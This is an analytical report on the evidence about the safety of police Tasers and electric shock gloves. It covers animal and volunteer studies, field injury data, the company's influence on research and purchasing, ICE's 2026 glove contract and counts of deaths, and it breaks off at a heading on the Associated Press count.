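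A pig on four legs is harder to knock down than a person on two, and the researchers expected that a person hit by an M26 would have great difficulty aiming a gun. The test therefore supports the claim that the M26 was stronger than its rivals, though it suggests that a 99.78% success rate may be too high. It was not a safety test, and the researchers recommended finding out whether darts in the chest could cause fibrillation, how drugs changed the risk, and what happened to people whom police shocked in the field. They described the existing research on safety as very limited and the volunteer reports as "essentially endorsements". They also cited a 1989 experiment in which a stun gun pressed to a pig's chest stopped its heart from contracting.

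### How much a clean record can rule out

The dossier records no deaths, which limits how high the risk of death could plausibly be. Suppose each use of a weapon has the same chance of death, *p*, and that uses are independent. The probability of seeing no deaths in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest risk consistent with no deaths is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

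For 915 people, the rule gives 3/915, or about 1 in 305. On its own, the registry can rule out only a risk of death higher than that, and the M26's true risk could be far lower. McBride and Tedder believed that police had used stun devices well over 100,000 times in the five years to 2005. A risk of 1 in 305 would mean about 330 deaths in 100,000 uses. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, the company would have needed about 300,000 uses without a death.

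The 192 discharges in the dog test are weaker evidence than 192 independent trials would be, because they all went into five animals. If a dog happens to be resistant to fibrillation, its fortieth shock adds little information to its first. With the dogs as the independent units, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, and *p* is about 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for so small a number and would give 60%.) Almost half of all such dogs could be susceptible to fibrillation under these conditions, and a sample of five would still miss it one time in 20. If every discharge counted as independent, the limit would be about 1 in 64. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how much dogs differ from one another.

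These limits depend only on the number of tests, not on how severe they were. A dog with a needle against its heart is in more danger than a person with a dart in the skin, so the dog test is better evidence than five uneventful cases of ordinary use would be. Most shocks in the human registry, however, were milder than those police give, so the registry is weaker evidence than the same number of police shocks would be.

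A registry of this size can easily miss a real danger, such as fatal falls. *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)* (Ackmann and Steven, 2024), a German review of the medical risks, cites an analysis that attributed 16 deaths to head injuries from Taser-induced falls. The analysts assumed 3 million uses, which gives a rate of 5.3 deaths per million. At that rate, we would expect about 0.005 deaths among 915 people. A test would need more than 560,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one such death, and they would have to fall as suspects do, unlike the volunteer at a demonstration in Reno, who was caught by another officer.

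### Healthy volunteers and the people police shock

A test without deaths is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test would have revealed the danger. A half-second shock from hip to calf sends little current near the heart, so it would probably be uneventful even if a five-second shock across the chest could kill. Such a test therefore gives a buyer almost no evidence about whether chest shocks are safe.

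The people whom police shock also differ from volunteers in ways that could affect the heart. They may have taken cocaine, which can make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, or been in a long struggle, which makes the blood more acidic. A thin person has less tissue between a dart and the heart. Zian Tseng, the San Francisco heart specialist, compared repeated shocks to Russian roulette. Longer or repeated shocks give a pulse more chances to arrive at the point in the heartbeat when the heart is most vulnerable.

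By 2005 there was still little research on any of this. In *Stun Gun Fallacy*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, Schlosberg (2005) criticised a San Diego study that the company had promoted. The study's 20 volunteers were healthy and sober, and their shocks lasted 2.4 seconds on average. That April, when thousands of agencies had already bought the weapons, the International Association of Chiefs of Police concluded that there was not yet any independent data on their safety for people affected by drugs or alcohol.

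McBride and Tedder defended the volunteer evidence. They found no deaths or lasting injuries in an informal count of about 40,000 shocks to police officers, and they noted that most people police shock are, like the volunteers, young men. This is a much better record than the M26 registry, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of death or lasting injury at about 1 in 13,000 shocks. But young male suspects can still be at risk from cocaine or an undiagnosed heart condition.

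Early volunteer studies could also have missed brief effects on the heart. *Cardiac stimulation with high voltage discharge from stun guns* (Nanthakumar, Massé and colleagues, 2008), a Canadian review, describes studies in which each police officer received one five-second shock in the back. Researchers in those studies recorded the heart's electrical activity before and after the shock but not during it, when the weapon's signal swamps the recording. If the shock had taken control of an officer's heartbeat but the normal rhythm had returned as soon as the current stopped, the recordings would have looked normal.

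Later studies tested more relevant conditions. In *Echocardiographic Evaluation of a TASER-X26 Application in the Ideal Human Cardiac Axis* (2008), Ho, Dawes and colleagues placed the probes so that the current crossed the heart, and watched the heart with ultrasound. According to Ackmann and Steven, several volunteer studies using ultrasound or electrical recordings have found no dangerous heart rhythms. However, one company test did find capture of a volunteer's heart in 2009, which suggests that a well-monitored volunteer study can detect a problem.

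The shocks can also interrupt breathing. VanMeenen, Lavietes and colleagues asked 23 trainees to try to inhale during a five-second shock from an X26 (*Respiratory and Cardiovascular Response during Electronic Control Device Exposure*, 2013). All of them stopped breathing normally, although their heart rates did not change significantly. Most people can safely go five seconds without a breath, but not several minutes. In a military experiment (*Electro-Muscular Disruption (EMD) Bioeffects*, 2008), two pigs died after about four minutes of continuous X26 current and another after ten. Pauses between shocks seem to help. In an Air Force study that McBride and Tedder describe, pigs received 36 five-second shocks in two sessions, with five-second breaks between shocks, and none died. Their blood became more acidic but recovered within an hour.

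### Captured hearts in pigs

In the M26's early years, there was a respectable theory that a Taser could not affect the heart. Its pulses are very short, and heart muscle responds more slowly than the nerves that control other muscles. Only 4% to 10% of the current reaching the chest affects the heart. McDaniel, Stratbucker and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiac Safety of Neuromuscular Incapacitating Defensive Devices*, tested the theory on nine pigs with a device whose output they could adjust. They found that fibrillation required a higher output than the standard one, and saw no disturbance in blood pressure.

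A 2006 study by the Canadian team that wrote the 2008 review had a different result. Police officers used real M26s and X26s to give six anaesthetised pigs a total of 150 shocks. Of the 94 shocks across the chest, 74 took over the heart's rhythm and drove it at an average of 324 beats a minute. None of the 56 shocks across the abdomen did. When applied across the chest, the X26 took over the rhythm almost every time, about twice as often as the M26.

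The researchers noticed that a pig's blood pressure sometimes vanished during a shock. To check that this was not an electrical artefact, they opened an artery and saw the blood stop pumping out. They then shielded their equipment well enough to record the heart's activity while the current was on. For 16 of the shocks, they gave the pigs adrenaline to imitate stress. Thirteen of these shocks took control of the heartbeat, one led to ventricular fibrillation and another to ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm.

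Taser objected that the synthetic adrenaline had made the pigs' hearts more vulnerable, as Girion reported. The objection is relevant to the fibrillation, which occurred only with adrenaline, but it does not explain the captures, because at least 61 of the 74 happened without the drug. Besides, a person fighting the police has plenty of natural adrenaline.

A second possible objection is that the metal catheters inside the pigs' hearts might have picked up current. Nanthakumar and colleagues answer that shocks to the abdomen captured no hearts even with catheters in place, and that shocks to the chest still stopped hearts from pumping blood after they removed the catheters. By 2008 two other groups had also reported captured hearts in pigs, and two of one group's pigs had gone into fibrillation immediately after a shock and died.

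The most serious doubt is whether pigs are a good guide to people. Laboratory pigs often weigh less than an adult, and their hearts lie closer to the darts and behave differently electrically. Nanthakumar and colleagues reply that manufacturers based their own safety margins on animals. That reply is only partly convincing, because if pigs are more susceptible than people, it was consistent for the company to treat a pig's survival as strong evidence of human safety and a pig's death as weak evidence of human danger. But the company could not claim that short pulses never stimulate the heart, because the pig tests had disproved this, as did later evidence from people. Doctors found that a pacemaker had recorded the pulses driving a man's heartbeat when he was shocked, though the pacemaker's wires may have contributed.

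Later pig experiments tested which weapons and dart positions are more dangerous. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2007), in *Taser Dart-to-Heart Distance That Causes Ventricular Fibrillation in Pigs*, looked for the greatest distance from the heart at which a dart could cause fibrillation. According to Ackmann and Steven, results across animal studies range from about 6 to 100 millimetres.

In *An evaluation of two conducted electrical weapons and two probe designs* (2013), Dawes, Ho and colleagues, with funding from Taser, compared the X26 with the newer, lower-charge X2 in pigs. The X26 captured the pigs' hearts 63% of the time, more than twice as often as the X2, and the researchers concluded that the X2 had a safety advantage. Taser's spokesman said the study compared two models and was not meant to establish the danger to people.

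*A comparison of three conducted electrical weapons* (2021) extended the work to the TASER 7, with 252 shocks to five pigs. The TASER 7 and the X2 performed about equally, and both caused fewer captures with a loss of blood pressure than the X26. The distance from dart to heart mattered more than the path of the current. Five pigs is as small a sample as five dogs, but the size matters less here because the researchers used all three weapons at each position on the same animal, so a resistant pig lowers every weapon's score. This design can rank the weapons, though it cannot measure the risk to a person.

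### Evidence from police work

To measure the risk to people, researchers need data from real arrests. The best-known study, led by the emergency physician William Bozeman, covered 1,201 people whom US police had shocked with M26s or X26s between 2005 and 2008. Doctors reviewed police and medical records and graded the injuries. Most were slight, such as dart punctures and bruises. Serious injuries were rare and included bleeding in the head and muscle breakdown.

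Two of the 1,201 died. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025) report in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* that both men had struggled intensely with police and collapsed after the shock, one five minutes later and the other 20 minutes later. One had an enlarged heart and cocaine in his blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. The medical examiner ruled out the Taser as a contributing factor in both cases. The delays support that ruling only with respect to fibrillation, which causes collapse within seconds.

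If neither death was due to the Taser, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 400 on the risk of death. This is only slightly lower than the limit from the company's registry, but it comes from the relevant population. Not all of the 1,201 people will have had darts on either side of the heart, so the upper limit for a shock across the chest is higher.

Researchers can also compare departments before and after they adopt the weapon. Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2009) surveyed 126 California police and sheriff's departments and received usable answers from 50 cities. Sudden deaths in custody, excluding shootings, were 6.4 times as frequent in the first year with Tasers as before. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with Bozeman's results. Departments may have changed other practices or begun recording deaths more carefully when they bought Tasers, and this type of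 survey cannot separate those effects from the effect of the shock.

In *Sudden cardiac arrest and death* (2012), Douglas Zipes, an Indiana cardiologist, described eight people who lost consciousness after an X26 shock to the chest. Seven died. For most of them, the first heart recording showed a dangerously fast or fibrillating rhythm, and Zipes concluded that the shocks could cause cardiac arrest. Mark Kroll and colleagues responded in *TASER electronic control devices and cardiac arrests* (2014), questioning whether the shocks had caused the arrests. Both sides had competing interests, since Zipes had been an expert witness for people suing the company and Kroll had owned its stock.

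Eight cases chosen because they ended badly can show that a Taser-induced cardiac arrest is possible, provided that the person collapsed at once and no other cause fits better, but they cannot show how often such arrests happen. A study by Swerdlow and colleagues, which Ackmann and Steven summarise, began with 118 deaths after Taser use and found a recorded heart rhythm for 56. Only four of the 56 showed fibrillation, and only one death involved an immediate collapse, as a Taser-induced cardiac arrest would require. This suggests that fibrillation explains few of the deaths, but it is not conclusive, because untreated fibrillation fades to a flat line within minutes, often before anyone attaches a monitor.

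The National Institute of Justice asked a panel of medical specialists to examine deaths after Taser use. In its final report in 2011, the panel found no conclusive medical evidence that short exposure carried a high risk of death or serious injury for healthy people who were neither stressed nor intoxicated. It considered the effects on children, older people, pregnant women and people with heart disease unclear. The finding about healthy people was reasonable on the evidence, but it applied to few police uses of Tasers, because most people are stressed when the police fire one at them.

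### Where medical opinion stands

Recent reviews agree that serious harm is uncommon. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) assessed 33 experimental studies and estimated the risk as low, especially for shocks of no more than 5 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two of the studies had a higher risk of bias, often because their samples were small or unrepresentative, but the better studies reached similar results. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) judged the weapon relatively safe if police use it lawfully, but said that it had played a part in a small number of deaths.

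There is also wide agreement that darts close to the heart can capture it, meaning that the pulses take over its rhythm, and that in pigs capture can turn into fibrillation. Ackmann and Steven consider fibrillation possible in people too, but very unlikely in practice. In 2017 the company's spokesman told Girion that its leaders did not believe any Taser had ever triggered a fatal cardiac arrest. The remaining dispute is about whether a Taser has ever done so, how often, and in which of the deaths that also involved drugs, illness and a struggle.

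The answer may depend on the people researchers have studied least. About a quarter of the people whom police shock are in mental distress, yet Ackmann and Steven found hardly any studies of the effects on them. Stimulants and some psychiatric medicines can disturb the heart's rhythm by themselves. A large randomised trial would settle much of this, but ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers shock people who are psychotic or high on cocaine. The practical alternative is to keep careful records of real arrests, but the records so far are poor. Nielsen and colleagues found 19 usable studies of injuries from various kinds of police force. The reported injury rate for Tasers ranged from 0 to 75.6%, partly because researchers disagreed about whether a dart puncture counts as an injury.

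The research also lags behind the weapons. The most-studied model, the X26, has been discontinued. The TASER 10 now raises the question of longer shocks. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, tested extended exposure on volunteers because a weapon fired from far away, for instance by a drone, may have to keep someone down until officers arrive. They studied the wounds around the darts, which are unlikely to be the main danger if the current stays on for minutes.

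## How sellers shaped the evidence and the purchase

TASER International paid for a good deal of the research on its own weapons. It also paid police officers who advised on purchases, and it wrote the marketing and training material that departments relied on and set the terms of sale. Each of these four kinds of influence needs its own evidence, because a company that paid a police officer, for example, did not necessarily distort a study.

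### Who paid for the research

In 2011 Peyman Azadani and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed 50 studies to see whether those with ties to the company were more likely to call Tasers safe. They published the results as *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research are strongly associated with a conclusion of device safety*. Twenty-three of the studies had company funding or an author with company ties, and 22 of those concluded that Tasers were harmless or unlikely to do harm. Fifteen of the other 27 studies reached the same conclusion.

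The researchers expressed the difference as an odds ratio of 17.6. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 22 to 1 among the company-linked studies and 15 to 12, or 1.25 to 1, among the rest, and 22 divided by 1.25 is 17.6. About 96% of the company-linked studies found the weapon safe, against 56% of the others, so they were 1.7 times as likely to do so, not 17.6 times. Only one company-linked study dissented, and a second would have cut the odds ratio to 8.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 150, so the association is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

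The association could exist even if every researcher reported honestly. If the company mostly funded tests on healthy volunteers, while outsiders mostly shocked pigs with darts near the heart, their results would differ. The company may also have chosen researchers who already thought the weapon safe. Not all company-funded results were favorable. Taser funded the study by Dawes and colleagues in which the X26 often captured pigs' hearts. The 2011 team also had views of its own. It included Zian Tseng, who had warned publicly about repeated shocks, and Byron Lee, who had led the survey of sudden deaths in California.

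A police chief who judges the weapon by counting studies can still be misled. If the seller decides which questions get funded, the published research will lean towards questions with reassuring answers, even if every author is honest. A fairer test of bias would compare company-linked and independent studies that used the same animals, dart positions and shock duration.

Some of the company's ties to researchers were more direct than grants. Schlosberg reported that Robert Stratbucker, who ran the early pig and dog tests and became the company's medical director, received stock options, which become more valuable as the share price rises. The company did not routinely disclose this when it promoted his studies.

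The company's training slides also described two sources as independent without mentioning their ties to the company. One was Anthony Bleetman, a British emergency doctor who had consulted for the company and later co-wrote the 2022 review of Tasers in UK policing. The slides quoted his doubts that Tasers had caused any deaths but left out his advice to judge the weapon only as an alternative to firearms. The other was a US Defense Department study. Company officials had sat on three of its panels and supplied most of the research it used.

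### Police officers on the payroll

In March 2003 Sergeant Jim Halsted of the police department in Chandler, Arizona, urged his city council to buy a Taser for every patrol officer. He told the council that no deaths had been attributed to the M26. The council approved the purchase that day, spending about $193,000 on 300 Tasers and supporting equipment. Neither Halsted nor Taser's manufacturer told the council that he was one of the company's "master trainers" and held its stock options. According to Schlosberg, Halsted had not told his police chief either.

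Halsted and his family had received more than 1,000 shares and options. The share price more than doubled in the two months after the sale, and at the price's later peak their holding would have been worth over $300,000. The Chandler order can explain only part of that rise, because the company was selling to many other departments, but Halsted stood to gain from those sales too. The nonprofit newsroom Type Investigations reported in 2006 that he became the company's regional sales manager for the Southwest two months after the vote.

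There were similar cases outside Chandler. A Minneapolis officer received stock options while he was his department's main contact on Taser purchases. A Phoenix city councillor spoke to San Francisco's police commission about Tasers, and the company did not disclose that it was paying him. In 2002 the company also appointed Bernard Kerik, who had been New York's police commissioner during the September 11 attacks, to its board. Its annual revenue rose from just under $7 million in 2001 to $68 million in 2004. Type Investigations partly credits Kerik for this growth, though the M26 and X26 were also much stronger than the company's earlier product.

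Serving and retired chiefs later had similar ties to the company, which by then was also selling body cameras. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported that the company was paying for chiefs' flights and hotels when they spoke at its promotional events. The company had also hired recently retired chiefs as consultants, sometimes within months of their cities signing contracts.

It is hard to say how many sales the payments produced, since an officer who becomes a master trainer probably admired the weapon before the company paid anything. Somebody also has to teach police how to use it. Norm Stamper, a former Seattle police chief, said that the demand for Tasers came from a search, often led by communities themselves, for alternatives to guns. The complaint about disclosure is better supported. Chandler's council thought it was hearing from its own expert and had no reason to discount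 what he told it. A spokesman for the gun maker Smith & Wesson told reporters that the company did not make such payments because it saw "somewhat of a conflict of interest".

TASER International declined to identify the serving officers who held its stock options and did not answer Type Investigations' request for an interview. Rick Smith called the company the target of a witch-hunt. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, opened an inquiry into the company in January 2005 and closed it the next year without taking action. Without admitting wrongdoing, the company paid $21.8 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who alleged that it had exaggerated the weapon's safety.

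### Marketing that became training

The company called its weapon "non-lethal", relying on a Defense Department definition that covers weapons meant to kill and injure significantly less often than conventional ones such as grenades and missiles. A weapon can therefore meet the definition and still kill people. Few city council members would have known this, and the company's press releases often used the word without explanation. Its spokesman, Steve Tuttle, said a Taser was no riskier than the painkiller Tylenol.

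The company also promoted the X26 as 5% more incapacitating than the M26, rating it at 105 "Muscular Disruption Units" against 100. The charge in each pulse had risen by 18%, according to the published specifications. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a buyer who saw only the first would have had little idea that the electrical output had changed so much.

Sceptical buyers can allow for the exaggeration that is normal in advertising, but police officers had less chance to do so because the same claims reached them as training. In 2005, Schlosberg surveyed 79 departments in northern and central California, 56 of which had Tasers. Only four of those 56 had written any of their own training material, and the rest used the company's slides.

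Version 11 of the slides said there were no reports of Tasers causing death. By Schlosberg's count, 39 people had died after police used one on them. Most of them may have died of something else, so the count does not prove the slide wrong, but an officer who read only the slide would not have known there was any question about whether Tasers could kill. The slides also reported no long-term injuries among an estimated 50,000 volunteers. But Samuel Powers, an Arizona sheriff's deputy, had fractured a vertebra during a training shock in 2002. A doctor working for the company had written a memo about his case, and Powers was suing.

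The warnings in Version 12 were better. They covered the risk that the strain of being incapacitated could injure or even kill someone, and they included advice to avoid prolonged shocks where practicable. But Version 12 still contained the claim about long-term injuries in four places. It also included an instruction to always be ready to give more than one shock, especially to people on drugs. Only 13 of the 56 departments were using Version 12. Eleven were using Version 11, and two were still teaching from Version 6, which dated from 2002. No one made sure that the company's corrections reached the officers who had trained on older versions.

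In 2005 the company also sued the publisher of *USA Today* for libel after the newspaper reported that a Taser's output was more than 100 times that of the electric chair. The report was wrong and the company had good reason to object, but a judge dismissed the suit because the error was not malicious. By then the company had hired two full-time litigators and set aside $7 million in a single year to defend its reputation and brand. No police department could match those resources in checking the company's claims.

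### Thousands of small purchases

No one decided that American police should carry Tasers. By 2001, 750 agencies had tested or deployed the M26 Taser. In 2002, 159 departments had a Taser for every officer, and by July 2005 the manufacturer counted 1,735 such departments. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that more than 7,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies had acquired Tasers. By 2020 nearly all agencies authorised such weapons, though an agency that authorises them may own only a few.

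Each buyer was making a much smaller decision. Chandler's council was deciding whether to spend $193,000, roughly $640 a Taser. A study able to measure a rare risk of death would have cost far more and needed hundreds of thousands of police uses, which no city could supply. A city that funded the study would also have paid for all of it, while every other city got the results free. It was reasonable for each department to leave the research to someone else, and almost all did.

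Departments could instead look at what others had bought. Those purchases are useful evidence if the earlier buyers examined the weapon themselves. But if they relied on the company's dossier, slides and trainers, a thousand purchases provide little more evidence about safety than one. The company could still cite its long list of customers, which became more persuasive with each sale.

Some police departments rejected Tasers, or shelved them after buying them. Ray Samuels, the police chief of Newark, California, decided against them because an officer could follow the maker's instructions exactly and still kill someone who posed no threat to life. The chief in Fort Wayne, Indiana, turned them down for lack of independent research on people with heart disease or drugs in their blood. Police in DeKalb County, Georgia, bought 125 Tasers in 2004. Their chief, Louis Graham, was a strong supporter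 at first, but he began reading the literature. The company then issued a bulletin saying that multiple shocks could impair breathing, and the county shelved the weapons in August 2005.

These were real reviews, and the DeKalb case shows that even a warning from the seller can prompt one. However, each review affected only its own jurisdiction. Samuels could keep Tasers out of Newark, but he could not require the company to run a test or stop a neighbouring city from buying them. The company lost an order and kept selling elsewhere.

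Dividing the decision among thousands of buyers also has advantages. One city's bad choice doesn't have to spread, and cities that wait can learn from those that buy early. A national authority might have approved the M26 in 2000 on the evidence available then, and its approval would have been harder to reverse than Chandler's. But local control works less well when every city gets its information from the same company.

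Discounts and grants make each purchase look even smaller. The company has given departments credit for trading in old Tasers, and it later sold the weapons through multi-year plans that include a replacement. A department with such a plan can receive a new model without asking its council whether it should have Tasers at all. Federal money has a similar effect, because a council examines a purchase less closely when someone else is paying. Type Investigations reports that police agencies received large amounts of Homeland Security grant money after the September 11 attacks, when many of them were looking for new equipment, but it does not say how much of that money was spent on Tasers.

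### The shock gloves

A single national buyer does not necessarily examine a weapon more carefully. In 2005 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, decided not to buy Tasers because of safety concerns. In August 2026 it agreed to buy thousands of gloves that give electric shocks.

The gloves come from Compliant Technologies, a Kentucky company. They work as ordinary patrol gloves until the officer presses a button, and then they shock any bare skin they touch, causing mainly pain. Kenneth Corey, who spent more than three decades in the New York police, is 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighs about 250 pounds. He told NPR that his knees buckled when someone wearing the glove just grabbed his wrist (*ICE plans to outfit officers with electric shock gloves*, 2026).

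Some jails and police departments had already bought small numbers of the gloves and were using them. Ramirez Uribe (2026) reports in *A perfect tool for abuse* that senior supervisors at the Tarrant County jail in Texas had had them for a year and had used them a few times, successfully according to the sheriff. The sheriff of Sacramento County, California, spent $35,000 on 20 gloves and bands, according to KALW's *Bill to ban shock gloves advances* (2026). Purchases of that size drew little attention elsewhere.

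Human Rights Watch's *US ICE to Deploy Dangerous ‘Electric Shock Gloves’* (2026) notes that ICE announced its plan on 10 August, with a budget of $10 million to $20 million. On 26 August, ICE awarded a sole-source contract, one made without competing bids, for $16,700,640. Federal law allows such a contract when only one responsible supplier can meet the agency's needs, so whether a purchase qualifies depends on how the agency describes those needs.

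ICE's *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition* sets very narrow requirements for the device. It had to be wearable on the hands or easy to carry, work at 324 to 362 volts, and deliver 25 to 30 pulses a second, with current flowing 0.348% of the time. These requirements read like the specifications of a product ICE had already chosen. Between mid-June and July, officials searched the market for devices that give low-voltage shocks on contact with bare skin, and found one supplier, Compliant Technologies. They ruled out Tasers partly because the company markets its product as a normal glove until an officer activates it. If ICE had asked for a safe way to handcuff someone who is hiding their hands, it could have compared the gloves with other equipment, or with better training in holds.

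The justification lists a "remote-controlled option" for controlling prisoners in transit, but the gloves work by touch. The phrase would better suit a band that a prisoner wears, and it may have come from a description of another device. ICE also concluded that it could not buy the training separately because the manufacturer was the only source. Officers may therefore learn about the gloves' risks from the company that sells them, as California's police did with Tasers.

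News reports disagree about how many gloves ICE bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE awards $16.7M contract to buy 6,000 pairs of gloves* (2026) gives 6,000 pairs, while Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE moves forward on procuring thousands of shock gloves*, counts 6,650 devices. Both numbers have a basis in ICE's paperwork, which refers to 6,000 "units" but orders 6,650 sets of some accessories. The price suggests that a unit is a pair. Excluding $173,890 for items such as testers and disinfectant, the contract comes to about $2,485 per unit if ICE bought 6,650 units, or $2,754 if it bought 6,000. Ramirez Uribe puts the price of a pair at $2,400. If the units were single gloves, ICE would be paying more than twice that for a pair.

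### What testing is public

ICE calls the gloves non-lethal and their pulses "low-level", and cites no safety test for either claim. Their voltage is low compared with a Taser's, but they could deliver as much charge or more. ICE specified 72.4 to 111.7 microcoulombs a pulse, and the published figure for the Taser X26 was 100. At 25 to 30 pulses a second, the gloves would deliver roughly 1,800 to 3,350 microcoulombs a second, compared with 1,900 for the X26.

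The gloves are not necessarily as dangerous to the heart as an X26, because a Taser's darts can land on either side of the chest, whereas the glove's current probably stays close to the hand touching the skin, much as in drive stun. The two sets of figures may also come from different measurement methods. But the comparison raises the question of what happens when an officer holds an active glove against a thin person's chest, which a safety test could answer. ICE's specifications set no limit on the length of a shock.

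The manual for Compliant Technologies' electric shock gloves is less reassuring than the company's marketing. Dan De La Cruz, the company's president, said in a podcast that the gloves were "so benign and humane that nobody gets hurt". According to Ramirez Uribe, the manual warns that they may contribute to death or serious injury and can change the heart's rhythm. It recommends against using them on small children, pregnant women, elderly people and people with severe disabilities. 404 Media's *Here's the Manual for ICE's Electric Shock Gloves* reports a warning about "sudden death". Manufacturers often list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that the gloves have killed anyone, only that the company would not repeat its president's claim in the document that matters most in court.

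Relatives of a 43-year-old man who died in custody in Madison County, Kentucky, in 2024 are suing over his death. Jail staff had shocked him 27 times with the gloves and 13 times with a Taser. Because staff used both weapons, it will be difficult to establish what part the gloves played, if any.

The most informative public test of the gloves measured how well they helped guards control prisoners, not how safe they were. *What Army study found about shock gloves purchased by ICE* (Foley, 2026) describes an exercise that the Army ran in October 2024 at its prison at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Employees played prisoners who resisted being moved, some fighting as hard as they could, and guards tried to control them with and without the gloves. The role-players stopped resisting within seconds when a glove touched their skin. With the gloves, guards removed prisoners from their cells faster and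 with less effort, but escorting a prisoner took about as long as it did without them. The Army credited the gloves with preventing injuries.

That is good evidence that the gloves work, at least on people who have agreed to take part. It also supports the claim that a short shock can replace a longer struggle in which someone might get hurt. But the shocks left participants sore, tired, and afraid of another. Those with wet or oily skin described stronger effects, and one felt discomfort for half an hour. The role-players were Army employees, several of them large men, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the gloves affect the people whom the manual warns against shocking. ICE's leaders knew of the findings before they signed the contract. The public learned of them only because American Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the study through a lawsuit.

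### Objections, and what has happened since

Democrats in Congress objected to the purchase. Sixteen senators wrote to ICE on 27 August urging it to cancel, and hours later the agency published notice that it had already signed the contract. In a letter of 31 August, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) focused on ICE's plan to use the gloves for crowd control. They argued that an officer in a crowd cannot know who is pregnant or has a serious disability. They asked for the contract, the training material and the rules on use by 14 September. As members of the minority party, they could not compel ICE to answer.

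ICE intends officers to use the gloves on people who resist "actively or passively", which would include a protester who sits down and refuses to move. In 2005, the Police Executive Research Forum, a group of police leaders, recommended a narrower use for Tasers, only on people who were aggressively resisting. Christopher Schneider, a sociologist at Brandon University in Canada who studies policing, worries that officers could easily abuse the gloves because they leave no marks. De La Cruz presents the lack of visible force as an advantage. At a demonstration, he said that striking or kneeling on a suspect does not look good on camera, then shocked a volunteer and pointed out that the camera had recorded no blow.

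Supporters reply that officers need something between an empty hand and a gun. Tom Homan, the White House's border chief, said the gloves could prevent deadly encounters. Jim Cooper, the Sacramento sheriff, asked what could be wrong with a tool milder than a Taser. Corey thinks the gloves' effects will depend on an agency's policies and supervision, and that the glove itself is not the problem. ICE has promised to use the gloves under an approved policy but has not published one. The gloves record each activation, which would help an investigator if ICE required officers to report their use.

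California's legislature responded within days, passing a temporary ban on the gloves on 31 August that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. According to *New California law bans officers from using gloves that deliver electric shocks* (Austin, 2026), the ban covers local, state and federal officers from 2027 until 2030, and the state's Justice Department must study the gloves' safety and report by 2029. The bill also barred the use of state money to buy them. LaShae Sharp-Collins, the Assembly member who introduced it, wanted a pause while the state examined the risks. No American authority took a similar step with the Taser. She said ICE's plan had prompted the bill. Jails had already been using the same gloves, and only the buyer and the size of the order had changed.

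The ban may not apply to ICE, the agency that prompted it. Kevin Johnson, an emeritus law professor at the University of California, Davis, expects the courts to find that a state cannot decide how federal officers are armed, since federal law generally overrides state law. If they do, the ban would still stop Cooper's deputies from using the 20 devices they already have.

By 10 October ICE had not announced that any officer was using the gloves, and Homan had said that it could "be awhile" because the agency was still working on training and policy. The senators had received no reply, according to Foley. The contract gives Compliant Technologies six months to deliver, until late February 2027, perhaps two years before California's safety study is due.

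## Counting deaths

Reuters reporters traced deaths after police Taser use back to 1983, the earliest case they could find, but nobody published a thorough national count until 2017. Kornblum and Reddy (1991), in *Effects of the Taser in Fatalities Involving Police Confrontation*, had already examined 16 such deaths, all of young men with a history of drug abuse. They attributed 11 to overdoses, three to gunshots, and one to heart disease combined with the shock, and could not determine the cause of the last. The cause is also hard to establish for many of the deaths in later, larger counts, because many people who die after a Taser shock had also taken drugs, had a weak heart or suffered other injuries.

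Newspapers and campaigners made the first long lists of deaths. *167 cases of death following stun-gun use* (Anglen, 2006) listed deaths in the United States and Canada since September 1999, and Amnesty International had counted 700 by the end of 2016. Governments were better placed to count them, since they run the police and issue death certificates. But *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* (So, 2020) reported that no government agency tracked how often police used Tasers or how many of those uses ended in death.

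### The Reuters count

Reuters (2017) searched court records, police reports and news stories from 1983 to 31 July 2017 and found 1,005 people who had died after police used a Taser on them. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporters at first wondered whether they could find 50 lawsuits. They eventually found 442 deaths that had led to wrongful-death suits.

The reporters counted a death only if they could identify the person and confirm that police had used a Taser. They left out most people whom police had also shot with a gun, and more than three dozen deaths that appeared on other lists. Some of their decisions were debatable. For example, they included 17 people who choked on bags of drugs while police were shocking them, although the pathologists they consulted disagreed on whether a shock makes choking more likely.

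According to So, the total had reached 1,081 by the end of 2018. (The Congressional Research Service mistakenly gives the end date as July 2017, which belongs to the earlier total of 1,005.) The public database *Fatal Encounters* uses a different method, sorting each police-related death under one main circumstance. It had 803 deaths under "Tasered" for 2000 to 2017, according to *Using Crowd-Sourced Data to Explore Police-Related-Deaths in the United States (2000–2017)*.

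Reuters also sought the official ruling on the cause of each death. It obtained rulings for 712 of the first 1,005 deaths, and 153 of them named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Reuters' *As Death Toll Keeps Rising, US Communities Start Rethinking Taser Use* reports that by early 2019 the news agency had rulings for 779 of 1,081 deaths, and that 21% of those rulings, or about 163, named the Taser. The 21% is a share of the 779 known rulings, not of all 1,081 deaths, because the other 302 rulings are unknown. If the same share of those 302 named the Taser, the total would be about 226.

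### The Associated Press count

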